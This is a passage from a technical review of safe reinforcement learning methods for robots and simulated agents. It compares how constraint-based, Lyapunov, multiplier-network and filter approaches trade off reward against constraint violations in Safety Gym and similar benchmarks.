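Ending the episode at any violation is impractical for a robot that breaks some limit at almost every step when training begins. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, replace the all-or-nothing rule with a probability of termination, δ, that grows with the size of the violation:

δ = max over constraints i of pᵢ · min(vᵢ / vᵢᵐᵃˣ, 1).

vᵢ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i, or zero if it does not. The scale vᵢᵐᵃˣ is a moving average of the largest recent violation. It shrinks as the robot improves, so small violations then count for more. The designer chooses pᵢ, the highest termination probability for limit i.

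The algorithm lets the simulation continue, so the robot can learn to recover, but it multiplies the current reward and all later ones by 1 − δ. Suppose a motor exceeds its torque limit by 0.5 newton metres, the largest recent excess is 2 newton metres and p is 0.25. Then δ = 0.25 × (0.5/2) = 0.0625, and the robot loses about 6% of its current and future reward. After ten such steps, later rewards are reduced to about 52% of their original value.

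The violation is still worthwhile if it raises the current and future reward by more than about 7%. CaT therefore penalizes violations, as a Lagrangian method does, but the penalty is a share of the reward. That share doesn't change if the designer doubles all the rewards, although the rewards must not be negative.

Chane-Sane and colleagues trained a four-legged robot, Solo-12, with more than 60 constraint terms. They set p to 1 for collisions and excessive foot forces. For the other constraints, they raised p from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. The table shows results on flat ground in simulation, averaged over four training runs.

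| Method | Reward | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| CaT | 682.9 | 0.5% |
| N-P3O, a penalty-based version of PPO | 593.2 | 8% |
| CaT with p = 1 for every limit | 0 | – |
| Termination at any violation | 0 | – |

The two strict versions learned nothing, probably because the untrained robot always broke some limit and so never received any reward. The comparison did not include a Lagrangian method.

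The researchers then transferred the policies to the real robot, which had to climb stairs from the front and sideways, walk up a slope and mount a platform about as high as its body. The robot succeeded in 79% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. When they expressed the walking task as a constraint instead of a reward, success rose to 91%, but the robot exceeded the limit 1.7% of the time. Enforcing rules about walking style on the obstacles as well as on flat ground cut success to 34%, because the robot has to tilt its body to climb.

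### A comparison on 22 tasks

Moghimi and Ávila Pires compared PPO versions of Sauté RL and early termination with PPO-Lagrangian on 22 Safety Gymnasium tasks, with a cost budget of 25. They trained each agent five times and tested every run on 1,000 episodes. The average cost was within budget in 12 tasks for PPO-Lagrangian, 16 for Sauté RL and 17 for early termination. The table gives the average reward in five of the tasks, with the average cost in brackets.

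| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | Sauté PPO | Early-terminated PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, running with a speed limit | 3,167 (27.9) | 2,711 (17.5) | 1,900 (13.3) |
| Point robot, reaching goals | 16.0 (21.1) | 6.2 (21.1) | 15.7 (18.4) |
| Car robot, reaching goals | 14.8 (22.6) | 9.6 (22.6) | 18.7 (18.4) |
| Car robot, pressing buttons | 0.1 (41.3) | −0.3 (31.6) | 4.7 (25.9) |
| Car robot, circling | 18.4 (22.8) | 13.5 (13.2) | 14.4 (8.6) |

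Sauté RL earned less reward than PPO-Lagrangian in 19 of the 22 tasks. In six tasks even its average cost was over budget, although the method is designed to keep every episode within budget. The guarantee applies to the optimal policy under an infinite penalty, and training did not produce such a policy.

Early termination earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian in half the tasks. Its average cost never exceeded the budget by as much as 1, and in the tasks where it was over budget, the cost hardly varied between runs. This suggests that test episodes also ended when the budget ran out. If so, the termination rule partly explains the low costs, and a robot that kept going after its budget ran out could incur higher ones.

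### Larger states, flat penalties and unsafe training

Adding a budget for each constraint enlarges the state, and Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that a Lagrangian method may need less experience. But the extra information can also make learning easier. Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested their own Lagrangian agent with and without the remaining budget in its state. In the car robot's goal task with a budget of zero, including the remaining budget raised the reward from −0.1 to 7.5 and lowered the cost from 2.1 to 0.5.

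Discounting can undo this benefit. At γ_c = 0.99, the recursion multiplies an unspent budget by about 150 over 500 steps, so the agent has to handle a very wide range of values. In a simulated running task with a budget of 25, Moghimi and Ávila Pires's agent had an average cost of 25 when the budget was undiscounted and 130 when it was discounted. Sootla and colleagues also left the budget undiscounted in their Sauté experiments.

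Another criticism is that Sauté RL's flat penalty treats an episode that exceeds the budget by 1 much like one that exceeds it by 100, so a failing agent gets little guidance on how to improve. Moghimi and Ávila Pires discuss a 2024 alternative by Jiang and colleagues that makes the penalty proportional to the cost. However, it applies the penalty for the whole episode's cost at the moment the agent exceeds the budget, and this sudden jump is hard for a critic to learn. The graded terminations in CaT avoid the jump, and other methods add a learned cost to the designer's own. The remaining budget also gives some warning before a violation, but only after the agent has incurred some cost.

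The most serious objection is that none of these changes protects an untrained agent, which has to break the limit before it can learn from the penalty. Sootla and colleagues say that their approach inevitably produces a burst of violations at the start of training, and that preventing it would require further assumptions about the environment. Early violations do no damage when a robot is trained in simulation, as Solo-12 was.

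Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, make such an assumption. The designer supplies a behaviour policy, π_b, that varies its actions but stays within a safe set of states. It can come from an existing controller or from recordings without violations. The agent learns Q from this policy's experience alone and then favours the more rewarding of its actions:

π(a|s) is proportional to π_b(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β).

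As in ALGD, β controls how random the policy is. Suppose three actions have Q values of 1, 2 and 10. If π_b picks each of the first two half the time and never picks the third, then at β = 1 the new policy picks them about 27%, 73% and 0% of the time. Because π_b never picks the third action, the new policy never does either, however high its Q value.

Lim and colleagues report that their method behaves more safely than existing methods and performs comparably or better. However, for continuous actions they build π_b with Gaussian noise, which can produce unsafe actions, and they accept a small probability of reaching unsafe states in practice. The agent also cannot discover a safe action that π_b never takes.

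## Does the constraint or the solver make the difference?

Comparisons of energy functions with Lagrangian methods often mix two separate choices. The first is the constraint, which can limit the average total cost or apply in every state. The second is how to enforce it, either with a multiplier that shapes the policy during training or with a filter that corrects each action before the agent takes it. The table gives one method for each combination.

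| Constraint | Multiplier in training | Correction when acting |
|---|---|---|
| Average total cost | PPO-Lagrangian | Lyapunov safety layer |
| Every state | SSAC | ISSA |

SSAC defines its constraint with an energy function but enforces it with Lagrange multipliers. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) does the same with PPO for self-driving cars. The Lyapunov safety layer instead uses a kind of energy function to enforce a CMDP's budget.

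A test of PPO-Lagrangian against ISSA changes both the constraint and the solver, so it cannot show which one matters. In experiments that change one factor at a time, better solvers mostly make training steadier and keep costs closer to the limit. The experiments that reached zero violations did so by changing the constraint or the cost signal.

### A Lyapunov function inside a CMDP

Control engineers use Lyapunov functions to prove that a system settles down. Such a function measures a kind of energy that the system keeps losing. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use one to turn a budget on total cost into a condition on each state. Their function L(s), which is not the Lagrangian, is an upper limit on the cost that the agent can still expect from state s onward. It must be at most d in the starting state, and every new policy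 must satisfy

c(s) + E[L(s′)] ≤ L(s) in every state.

L therefore has to fall, on average, by at least the cost of the current step. Summing this condition over an episode shows that the expected total cost is at most the budget d. An unlucky episode can still exceed the budget, since L only has to fall on average.

To construct L, the algorithm starts with a baseline policy that is already within budget and spreads the unused budget over the episode. In the simplest version, each step receives an allowance of

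ε = (d − baseline's expected cost) / expected number of steps.

L(s) is then the baseline's expected total of c + ε from state s onward. With this L, the condition means that in each state, the new policy's expected L at the next state can exceed the baseline's by at most ε.

For example, if the budget is 25, the baseline has a cost of 5 and episodes last 100 steps, then ε = 0.2. Suppose the baseline always takes a cautious action that leads to a state with L = 10, and a faster action leads to one with L = 12. The new policy may take the faster action up to 10% of the time. This policy then becomes the baseline, and the algorithm recalculates L.

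If the calculations are exact, every policy in this sequence stays within budget and earns at least as much reward as the one before. The method is guaranteed to find the best CMDP policy only if the baseline is already close to it, which is hard to check without knowing that policy. It also needs a starting policy that is within budget. Jeddi, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh (2021) point out in *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning* that no such policy is known in advance for many complex tasks.

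### The same budget with different solvers

Chow and colleagues compared their method with a Lagrangian one on the same CMDP, so only the solver differed. The agent had to cross a 25-by-25 grid, with a 5% chance of a random move at each step and a limit of five obstacle hits. When the algorithms knew the transition rule, Lyapunov-based policy iteration stayed within the limit and performed well at every obstacle density from 0% to 50%. The Lagrangian method was near-optimal in most settings but began to exceed the limit as obstacles became denser.

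The results were similar when agents learned from experience. Once a Lyapunov agent had found a safe policy, its later policies stayed safe. The Lagrangian agents often got less reward and were more likely to exceed the budget during training, even with a multiplier chosen by extensive search. Learning the multiplier instead gave similar or worse results.

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, extend the method to continuous actions in two ways. One version adjusts the policy's parameters at each update, using a constraint that reduces to the one in CPO. The other is the Lyapunov safety layer, which corrects each action with the same kind of formula as the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues:

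a = a_w − max(0, w·(a_w − a_B) − ε) w / ‖w‖².

Here a_w is the action the policy proposes, a_B is the baseline's action, and w is the rate at which expected future cost changes with the action. The layer leaves a_w unchanged unless it would exceed the step's allowance.

In simulated robot tasks with the same underlying learning algorithms, both versions quickly brought the cost below the limit, while the Lagrangian method's cost fluctuated around the limit. The safety layer often learned faster and with fewer violations than the version that adjusts parameters.

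However, a better solver did not guarantee that the agent met the limit. In a navigation task with a cap on collision energy, every method finished above the cap. Chow and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors, randomness and an overly strict cap. A policy with the safety layer still drove a real robot 500 metres through an office while avoiding people walking there. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that there may be no permitted action for such a layer to choose, and that its corrections can distort the learning signal or make the policy too cautious.

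### One multiplier for every state

A CMDP has one constraint on total cost, so it needs only one multiplier. A state-wise problem has a separate constraint in each state, and the right multiplier can differ between states. Suppose that driving fast in a narrow corridor adds 6 to the expected reward and 2 to the expected cost, which breaks the limit there. The robot will slow down only if the multiplier is above 3. On an open floor, a shortcut adds 1 to the reward and 0.5 to the cost, which is within the limit. The robot would reject this shortcut if the multiplier were above 2, so no single multiplier gives the right behaviour in both places.

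*Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) introduced the multiplier network λ(s) that SSAC later adopted. Feasible actor-critic (FAC) requires the expected discounted cost to be at most d from every feasible starting state, so safe starting states can't offset dangerous ones. This constraint is weaker than g(s) ≤ 0 at every step, because a positive d still permits some unsafe steps.

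The network's parameters ξ follow the update

ξ ← ξ + β (Q_c(s, a) − d) ∇λ(s),

where β is the step size and Q_c is the expected future cost. The multiplier settles at a positive value where the limit holds the policy back and keeps growing in infeasible states, so a very high multiplier also serves as a warning. In one test, the multiplier was high while moving blocks surrounded the robot, and it dropped once they moved away.

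Ma and colleagues tested FAC in Safety Gym with a limit of 10% unsafe steps. The table shows the results for the car robot's goal task.

| Method | Unsafe steps | Test episodes over the limit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAC | 6.1% | 8 of 100 | 7.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9.8% | 47 of 100 | 11.0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 12.3% | 69 of 100 | 12.5 |
| CPO | 16.7% | 77 of 100 | 18.6 |

PPO-Lagrangian met the limit on average, but almost half its episodes exceeded it. In a task with a point robot and buttons, FAC exceeded the limit in 3 episodes, compared with 52 to 73 for the other methods.

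These results do not isolate the effect of the constraint. FAC extends soft actor-critic, while the other methods extend PPO or TRPO. FAC's average was also far below the limit, which would reduce the number of bad episodes under any constraint.

Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that the state-wise problem yields at least as much reward as the CMDP. However, they also prove that, if every starting state is feasible, any policy that meets the state-wise limit also meets the average one, which means the best state-wise policy cannot earn more than the best CMDP policy. Both proofs can then hold only if the two policies earn the same reward, but in the table FAC earned the least.

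### Why multiplier networks oscillate

A multiplier network has the same delay as a single multiplier, and Zhang and colleagues identify several problems that make the delay worse. Raising λ in a dangerous state also raises it in similar states that are safe. When the policy learns to avoid a hazard, the network trains on fewer examples of it and can lose the high λ it had learned there. The network's structure also distorts the size of each update.

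For example, a simple network might compute λ(s) = w x(s), where x is 3 near an obstacle and 1 in open space. If the cost is 0.1 above the limit near the obstacle and exactly at the limit in open space, then with a step size of 1, λ should rise by 0.1 near the obstacle and stay the same in open space. The FAC update instead raises w by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, so λ rises by 0.9 near the obstacle and 0.3 in open space.

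The augmented Lagrangian multiplier network (ALaM), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in May 2026, first calculates what each multiplier should be:

target(s) = max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s)).

F(s) measures the expected future violations from state s, and ρ is the strength of the penalty. The network then learns to match these targets, as in ordinary supervised learning. In the example, the target rise is 0.1 near the obstacle and zero in open space, and the closest fit raises λ by 0.09 and 0.03, respectively. The fixed targets keep the network from overshooting as far as before.

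ALaM also adds the extra penalty of an augmented Lagrangian, like the one in ALGD, but calculates it for each state instead of each action. It raises ρ by 1% at a time while violations remain too high, up to a maximum of 5.

Zhang and colleagues compared five Lagrangian methods on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, with five training runs each. All five used soft actor-critic to maximise reward, so the differences came from how they handled safety. A plain single multiplier and FAC's network oscillated strongly. PID control and an augmented Lagrangian with a single multiplier were steadier but often earned less reward. ALaM had the best overall balance of reward and cost. In the harder button tasks, the plain single multiplier led to severe violations and FAC's network made the agent too cautious, while ALaM avoided both problems.

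A further test replaced ALaM's supervised targets with FAC's update and kept everything else the same. Training oscillated more, and both reward and safety got worse. Since the constraint was the same, the solver caused this difference. ALaM's learned multipliers were also more informative than FAC's. At high speed, ALaM's multipliers rose around obstacles, where the robot needs more room to brake, while FAC's became almost uniformly high.

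The experiments allowed F up to 0.1 instead of zero to avoid excessive caution, so they do not test a strict ban on violations. A limit of zero would also bring back the problem that the target can never fall, because F cannot be negative. Zhang and colleagues prove that ALaM converges to the best policy, but they assume that the networks make no errors, that reward is a concave function of the policy, and that violations are a convex function of it. They acknowledge that the usual way to avoid assuming concavity and convexity is difficult to apply to state-wise constraints.

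### AutoCost: the same solvers with a different cost signal

*AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) kept the solvers and a budget of zero but changed the cost. With the original cost, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian still committed violations in Safety Gym after training had converged. Lowering the budget below zero did not help PPO-Lagrangian. CPO reached zero violations with a budget of −1, but lost much of its reward.

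The researchers then assigned a cost to every step towards the nearest hazard. CPO quickly stopped violating the constraint but earned little reward, while PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero violations and earned a good reward. The effect of a cost signal therefore also depends on the solver.

AutoCost searches for a cost signal that works with both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. It adds the output of a neural network with 41 parameters to the original cost. The search starts with 50 random networks and uses each to train one agent per algorithm. It keeps the 10% of networks whose agents have the fewest real violations. If more than 10% reach zero violations, it keeps the ones among them with the highest rewards. It then randomly changes the networks it kept to produce the next 50. The search took about 54 hours on one computer.

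He and colleagues ran the search on one task, in which a point robot had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. They then used the best cost signal, unchanged, in other tasks, with five training runs each:

- With the point robot, both solvers reached zero violations in the original task and in three new combinations of task and obstacle.
- With the car robot, both solvers again reached zero.
- With the four-legged robot, only PPO-Lagrangian learned a useful policy without violations. CPO failed to learn the task with or without the new cost.

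Rewards were lower than with the original cost alone. A map of the learned cost showed that it penalised the area just outside each hazard, which gave the robot a safety margin. A large enough hand-made margin also eliminated violations, but reduced the reward much more.

Neither solver reduced the new total cost to its budget of zero. The agents still entered the margin, but they no longer entered the hazards. AutoCost therefore helped by moving the limit far enough from the hazards that agents could cross it without entering them, not by making the solvers better at meeting a zero budget.

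The joint synthesis experiments of Ma and colleagues support this conclusion for state-wise constraints. The experiments all used the same multiplier-network solver, and only the learned safety index eliminated violations in every task.

### Can a total budget become a limit on each step?

The choice of constraint would matter less if every CMDP could be rewritten with a limit on each step, and Wachi and colleagues offer a proof that it can. They set each step's limit to the remaining budget. Since costs are never negative, the total stays within budget exactly when no step's cost exceeds that limit. For a CMDP, they use the expected remaining budget.

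Converting a total budget into per-step limits is difficult because the remaining budget depends on the policy. In their definition of the per-step problem, the designer sets fixed limits in advance, and a valid conversion must allow exactly the same policies as the original constraint. A two-step task with a total budget of 1 shows that fixed limits cannot always meet this requirement.

| Policy | Cost of step 1 | Cost of step 2 | Within budget? | Budget left before step 2 |
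|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early risk | 1 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Late risk | 0 | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | No | 0 |

The limit on step 1 must be at least 1 to allow early risk, and the limit on step 2 must be at least 1 to allow late risk. But these limits also allow the third policy, which exceeds the budget. The conversion therefore works only if the limit on step 2 can change with the policy.

Fixed limits of 0.5 per step would guarantee that the budget is met, but they would rule out both of the acceptable policies in the table. In grid experiments by Chow and colleagues, methods that replaced the total budget with a stricter limit on each step were safe but hardly improved on their cautious starting policy. The Lyapunov method also uses a condition in each state, but it recalculates it whenever the policy changes.

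The conversion is more useful when every episode must stay within budget. The agent can then treat the remaining budget as part of the state, as in Sauté RL. The resulting limit on each step allows the same policies as the original budget, so it doesn't make the agent safer.

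## Direct comparisons of violations and reward

In direct comparisons, methods built on energy functions or reachability values have usually caused fewer violations than Lagrangian methods, often with little loss of reward, and some have caused none. However, the methods compared often had different information, training times or safety targets, which may explain part of the gap.

### ISSA in Safety Gym

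The filter ISSA has one of the best safety records. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports results on eight Safety Gym tasks in which a point robot had to reach goals or push a box while avoiding one or four obstacles. The paper compares ISSA, which corrected the actions of a PPO policy, with unconstrained PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and the learned safety layer of Dalal and colleagues. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO had a cost limit of zero, and each method had five training runs per task. The table shows averages over the eight tasks, relative to PPO.

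| Method | Reward | Final cost per episode | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| CPO | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Learned safety layer | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| ISSA with PPO | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |

ISSA's reward ranged from 108% of PPO's, with one small hazard, to 73%, when the robot had to push a box among four larger hazards. PPO-Lagrangian earned 72% of PPO's reward in that task and still had 63% of PPO's cost.

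The ISSA paper reports that ISSA earned 95% ± 9% of the reward of the three safe baselines, where the 9% is the spread between comparisons, not a margin of error. The average includes the safety layer, which hardly reduced the cost and so gave up no reward. Dalal and colleagues reported no violations with this layer in their own tasks. The ISSA paper attributes the layer's failure here to the robot's nonlinear motion, which the layer's linear model predicts poorly.

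The tasks were fairly easy. PPO-Lagrangian kept 98% of PPO's reward even with a cost limit of zero, whereas it kept only 24% with a looser limit of 25 in the 2019 study by Ray and colleagues. That study used more cluttered layouts and two harder robots. In the easiest ISSA task, PPO-Lagrangian's final cost was 59% higher than unconstrained PPO's, perhaps because violations were too rare for it to learn much from them.

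ISSA also worked for a four-legged robot with 12 controls, in a task with one hazard. ISSA had no violations and earned the highest reward, while PPO-Lagrangian and CPO earned much less than PPO.

In a task with four hazards, ISSA's reward fell by 26% when it searched in three directions instead of ten, because it had fewer safe actions to choose from. Running the simulator took about 98% of the search time.

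### SSAC and the reward for crossing hazards

SSAC trains the policy itself to respect a safety index, so it needs no filter. Ma and colleagues compared it with CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian, PPO-Lagrangian and ISSA in four Safety Gym tasks, with five training runs each. SSAC caused a few violations early in training and then none. CPO and the two Lagrangian methods had a cost limit of zero but kept causing a few violations even after their results levelled off.

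SSAC earned about as much reward as ISSA and learned faster. Ma and colleagues suggest that SSAC's early violations provided useful experience. SSAC may also have learned faster because it reuses stored experience, unlike PPO, the algorithm used with ISSA.

Some baselines earned more reward than SSAC, partly because they drove through hazards. A Safety Gym hazard is a marked area on the floor, so a robot can take a shortcut across it. Suppose the direct route to each goal takes 50 steps, five of them inside a hazard, and the detour takes 60. In 1,000 steps, a robot on the direct route reaches 20 goals and spends 100 steps in hazards. A robot on the detour reaches only 16, so the first robot's extra reward comes entirely from crossing hazards.

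Ma and colleagues also modelled a real road junction in the traffic simulator SUMO, where a car had to follow a set path without hitting other vehicles. All the methods followed the path well, so SSAC's safety reduced its reward only a little. The baselines kept colliding throughout training, while SSAC had few collisions after the early stages.

SSAC's cost rate at the junction settled at about 0.5%. Ma and colleagues inspected the remaining collisions and found that other vehicles sometimes drove into the agent's car after it had stopped, which they attribute to a flaw in the simulator. A policy can hardly learn to avoid such collisions, so a count of violations should separate them from those the agent causes.

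The researchers then ran the trained policies on a self-driving car's onboard computer, connected to the simulated junction. In selected left turns against a fast oncoming vehicle, SSAC either steered around it or braked and waited, while CPO hurried and crashed. These examples don't show how often the policies behaved this way.

### S-3PO without its filter

S-3PO trains a policy behind the ISSA filter, then removes it. Its developers tested it on nine simulated robot tasks from the GUARD suite, with two training runs per result. All the safe methods had a cost limit of zero. The table shows the average cost per episode in five of the tasks, with the reward in brackets. S-3PO ran without its filter in these tests. SCPO (state-wise constrained policy optimisation) limits the expected worst cost in an episode.

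| Task | TRPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | SCPO | S-3PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, 4 hazards | 0.26 (2.61) | 0.21 (2.55) | 0.05 (2.55) | 0 (2.39) |
| Point robot, 8 hazards | 0.52 (2.55) | 0.51 (2.59) | 0.07 (2.51) | 0.17 (2.42) |
| Point robot, 8 pillars | 3.16 (2.61) | 0.66 (2.62) | 0.26 (2.42) | 0.01 (2.03) |
| Four-legged ant, 1 hazard | 0.36 (2.64) | 0.22 (2.59) | 0.24 (2.63) | 0 (2.20) |
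| Two-legged walker, 1 hazard | 0.24 (2.58) | 0.17 (2.62) | 0.14 (2.64) | 0.34 (2.61) |

S-3PO had zero cost in four of the nine tasks and low cost in three others. With eight hazards, its cost was more than twice SCPO's. With eight pillars, its reward was 22% below TRPO's.

The results were worst on the walker, where S-3PO had the highest cost in the table. Even with the filter on during training, its cost of 0.27 was slightly above that of unconstrained TRPO. This may be because ISSA's design rule assumes the robot can accelerate and turn freely, which a walking robot cannot do.

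The S-3PO policy learned to rely less on the ISSA filter in most tasks. Among eight hazards, ISSA intervened about 34 times per 100 steps for an ordinary TRPO policy and about three times for S-3PO. For the walker, it intervened about three times per 100 steps with either policy.

### Reachability methods under a speed limit

In September 2026, Li and colleagues compared four earlier methods with Safe Score Matching (SSM), which combines a reachability value with a diffusion policy. Two of the four, RAC and RESPO, also learn which states can be kept safe. The other two, ALGD and CAL (conservative augmented Lagrangian), are Lagrangian methods and had a budget of 25.

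In the Safety Gymnasium tasks, a simulated running robot (HalfCheetah) and a simulated swimmer earned reward for moving forward and incurred a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit. Li and colleagues trained each method five times and tested each resulting policy on 50 episodes of 1,000 steps. The table gives the average and standard deviation over the five runs.

| Method | HalfCheetah reward | HalfCheetah cost | Swimmer reward | Swimmer cost |
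|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSM | 2,754 ± 13 | 0.0 ± 0.1 | 45 ± 6 | 0.5 ± 0.4 |
| RESPO | 2,323 ± 323 | 8.4 ± 3.9 | 37 ± 1 | 8.4 ± 1.3 |
| RAC | 5,014 ± 3,781 | 391.7 ± 536.3 | 75 ± 57 | 14.5 ± 28.4 |
| CAL | 2,631 ± 107 | 28.3 ± 12.5 | 31 ± 7 | 27.9 ± 21.3 |
| ALGD | 2,695 ± 99 | 42.0 ± 39.7 | 49 ± 4 | 6.5 ± 2.4 |

SSM had the lowest cost in both tasks. In HalfCheetah, it also earned more reward than every method except RAC.

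RAC earned a high reward, but in two of its five HalfCheetah runs the learned multiplier fell to about zero, and the robot then broke the speed limit at almost every step. The average cost was about 196 until 750,000 steps, which is what a single failed run would produce, and it had doubled by 1 million steps, when the second run had also failed. A method that requires safety at every step can therefore still fail badly if its solver fails.

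Whether the Lagrangian methods stayed within budget also depends on when they were tested. At 750,000 steps, CAL and ALGD were within their average budget of 25 in both tasks. At 1 million steps, CAL was over budget in both tasks and ALGD in one. CAL's excess of about 3 was small compared with the variation between runs.

RESPO trained for 10 million steps and the other methods for 1 million. RESPO learns only from its current policy's actions, so it normally needs more experience. After 1 million steps, its HalfCheetah reward was only 447. RAC's original settings were meant for 3 million steps, so Li and colleagues retuned it for the shorter run, but they also adapted SSM's safety signal to each of the two tasks.

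### Drones and a simulated F-16

Li and colleagues used three further tasks to test whether each method could identify unsafe starting states. One drone had to follow a circle within a narrow band of altitude, another had to hold a target position, and an F-16 had to level out close to the ground. Each method labelled a set of starting states as safe or unsafe, and its policy then flew the aircraft from each one.

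Li and colleagues measured the false-safe rate, which is the share of safe-labelled states from which the policy later violated the constraint, and coverage, which is the share of all states that a method labelled safe. If a method labels 80 of 100 states safe and the policy violates the constraint from four of them, the false-safe rate is 5% and coverage is 80%. If another method labels only 40 of the states safe and the policy violates the constraint from one, the false-safe rate falls to 2.5%, but coverage also falls to 40%.

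SSM followed the circle most accurately, finished closest to the target position and levelled out the F-16 most often. CAL wrongly labelled the most states as safe in every task, though it learns to estimate expected cost, not to classify states. In the F-16 task, RAC and EFPPO came closest to SSM's success rate but wrongly labelled more states as safe.

RESPO did better than SSM on some measures. In the circle task, it labelled more states safe and was right more often. It also stayed slightly closer to the target position over the last 50 steps.

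SSM's standard version broke a constraint in 11 of 500 test flights to the target position. Checking 32 possible actions instead of eight when judging each state removed all the violations, but the drone's average final distance from the target state rose from 0.32 to 0.45.

### How much the diffusion policy contributes

SSM differs from most competing methods in both its constraint and its type of policy. To test the effect of policy type, Li and colleagues trained two Lagrangian agents, one with a diffusion policy and one with a Gaussian policy, to drive a car robot to goals. The table shows both agents' results with a budget of zero, alongside SSM's.

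| Method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian, Gaussian policy | 29.0 | 5.67 |
| Lagrangian, diffusion policy | 36.3 | 1.27 |
| SSM, diffusion policy | 36.1 | 1.00 |

The diffusion agent's cost was 4.4 lower than the Gaussian agent's. Replacing the Lagrangian constraint with SSM's reachability rules lowered the cost by only another 0.27 and slightly reduced the reward. So most of the improvement in this task came from the policy and its training. SSM still had at least one violation in 6.5% of episodes.

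### SB-TRPO: a zero budget without an energy function

In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) tried to improve safety without an energy function or a reachability value. Their method, safety-biased trust region policy optimisation, solves a CMDP with a budget of zero.

When CPO is over its limit, it ignores reward and reduces cost as fast as it can. With a limit of zero, it may spend most of its training in this mode. SB-TRPO instead requires each new policy to satisfy

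C(π) ≤ C(πₖ) − β (C(πₖ) − c*),

where πₖ is the current policy, c* is the lowest cost that any sufficiently similar policy can reach, and β is between 0 and 1. Suppose the current cost is 20 and the lowest reachable cost is 12. With β = 0.75, the new policy must bring the cost down to 14 or less, and the algorithm chooses the one with the highest reward among those that do.

Wagner and colleagues prove that SB-TRPO converges to the lowest possible cost, and the best reward available at that cost, if β is below 1, updates are exact, and there are finitely many states and actions. The practical algorithm uses approximations. In one task, SB-TRPO's updates generally pointed in a direction that increased reward, while CPO's were mostly at right angles to that direction or pointed away from it.

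The experiments compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, all with a cost limit of zero. Each method had five training runs of 20 million steps. The table shows results for a task in which a point robot must reach goals among many hazards. C-TRPO is a variant of CPO, and CUP is a method that projects each policy update back towards the cost limit. The last column is the average reward over all episodes, with the reward set to zero in any episode with a violation.

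| Method | Reward | Cost | Episodes without violations | Safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% | 1.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% | 1.3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 79% | 0.09 |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% | −1.3 |
| C-TRPO | −2.5 | 8.7 | 88% | −2.2 |
| CUP | 7.2 | 110 | 15% | 0.95 |

CUP earned three times as much reward as SB-TRPO, but almost all of it came from episodes with violations. Safe reward corrects for this by counting those episodes as zero. However, a policy with negative reward would then improve its score by violating constraints.

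CPO and C-TRPO were safer than SB-TRPO but failed at the task. In the four tasks with pushing or goals, no method completed more than 93% of episodes without a violation, and the safest method in each had a negative reward. In an easier task, where a hopping robot had a speed limit, CPO had no violations and earned slightly more reward than SB-TRPO.

Wagner and colleagues also gave the baselines a limit of 15. The baselines became much less safe in the easier tasks with little gain in reward, while reward rose modestly in the harder tasks. The researchers suggest that rare cost signals and noisy estimates impair all these methods, and they recommend adding a separate safeguard when the agent acts in the real world.

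### The main figures side by side

The table collects the main numerical results. For each task, it shows the Lagrangian method that earned the most reward, with its cost limit in brackets. The units of reward and cost differ between rows. SSAC is missing because Ma and colleagues published its results as curves.

| Task | Method | Reward | Cost | Lagrangian method (limit) | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
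| Eight Safety Gym tasks, relative to PPO | ISSA | 0.94 | 0 | PPO-Lagrangian (0) | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Point robot, 8 hazards | S-3PO, no filter | 2.42 | 0.17 | TRPO-Lagrangian (0) | 2.59 | 0.51 |
| Walker, 1 hazard | S-3PO, no filter | 2.61 | 0.34 | TRPO-Lagrangian (0) | 2.62 | 0.17 |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | SSM | 2,754 | 0.0 | ALGD (25) | 2,695 | 42.0 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | SSM | 45 | 0.5 | ALGD (25) | 49 | 6.5 |
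| Car robot, goals | SSM | 36.1 | 1.0 | Diffusion policy (0) | 36.3 | 1.3 |
| Point robot, goals among many hazards | SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | PPO-Lagrangian (0) | 2.8 | 42 |

In every row, the two rewards are within 15% of each other, while the costs usually differ much more. S-3PO was safer except on the walker, where it was less safe, and the car robot, where the two methods were almost equal. Safety at every step therefore need not reduce reward much in these tasks.

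### Unequal information

The energy-function methods had more information about danger than the methods they were compared with. In the tests of ISSA and S-3PO, the cost for entering a hazard grew with the robot's depth inside it, and the cost for touching a pillar was 1. Both costs were zero until a violation happened, whereas the safety index gave advance warning.

The baseline policies could detect obstacles using readings from simulated laser and speed sensors, but they had to learn which readings indicated danger. ISSA's formula for the safety index already included much of that knowledge.

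ISSA also had the advantage of trying out actions in the exact simulator. PPO-Lagrangian received the same number of ordinary training steps but no such trials. ISSA's results therefore show what a filter can do with an accurate simulator, but not how well it learns from the same experience as the other methods.

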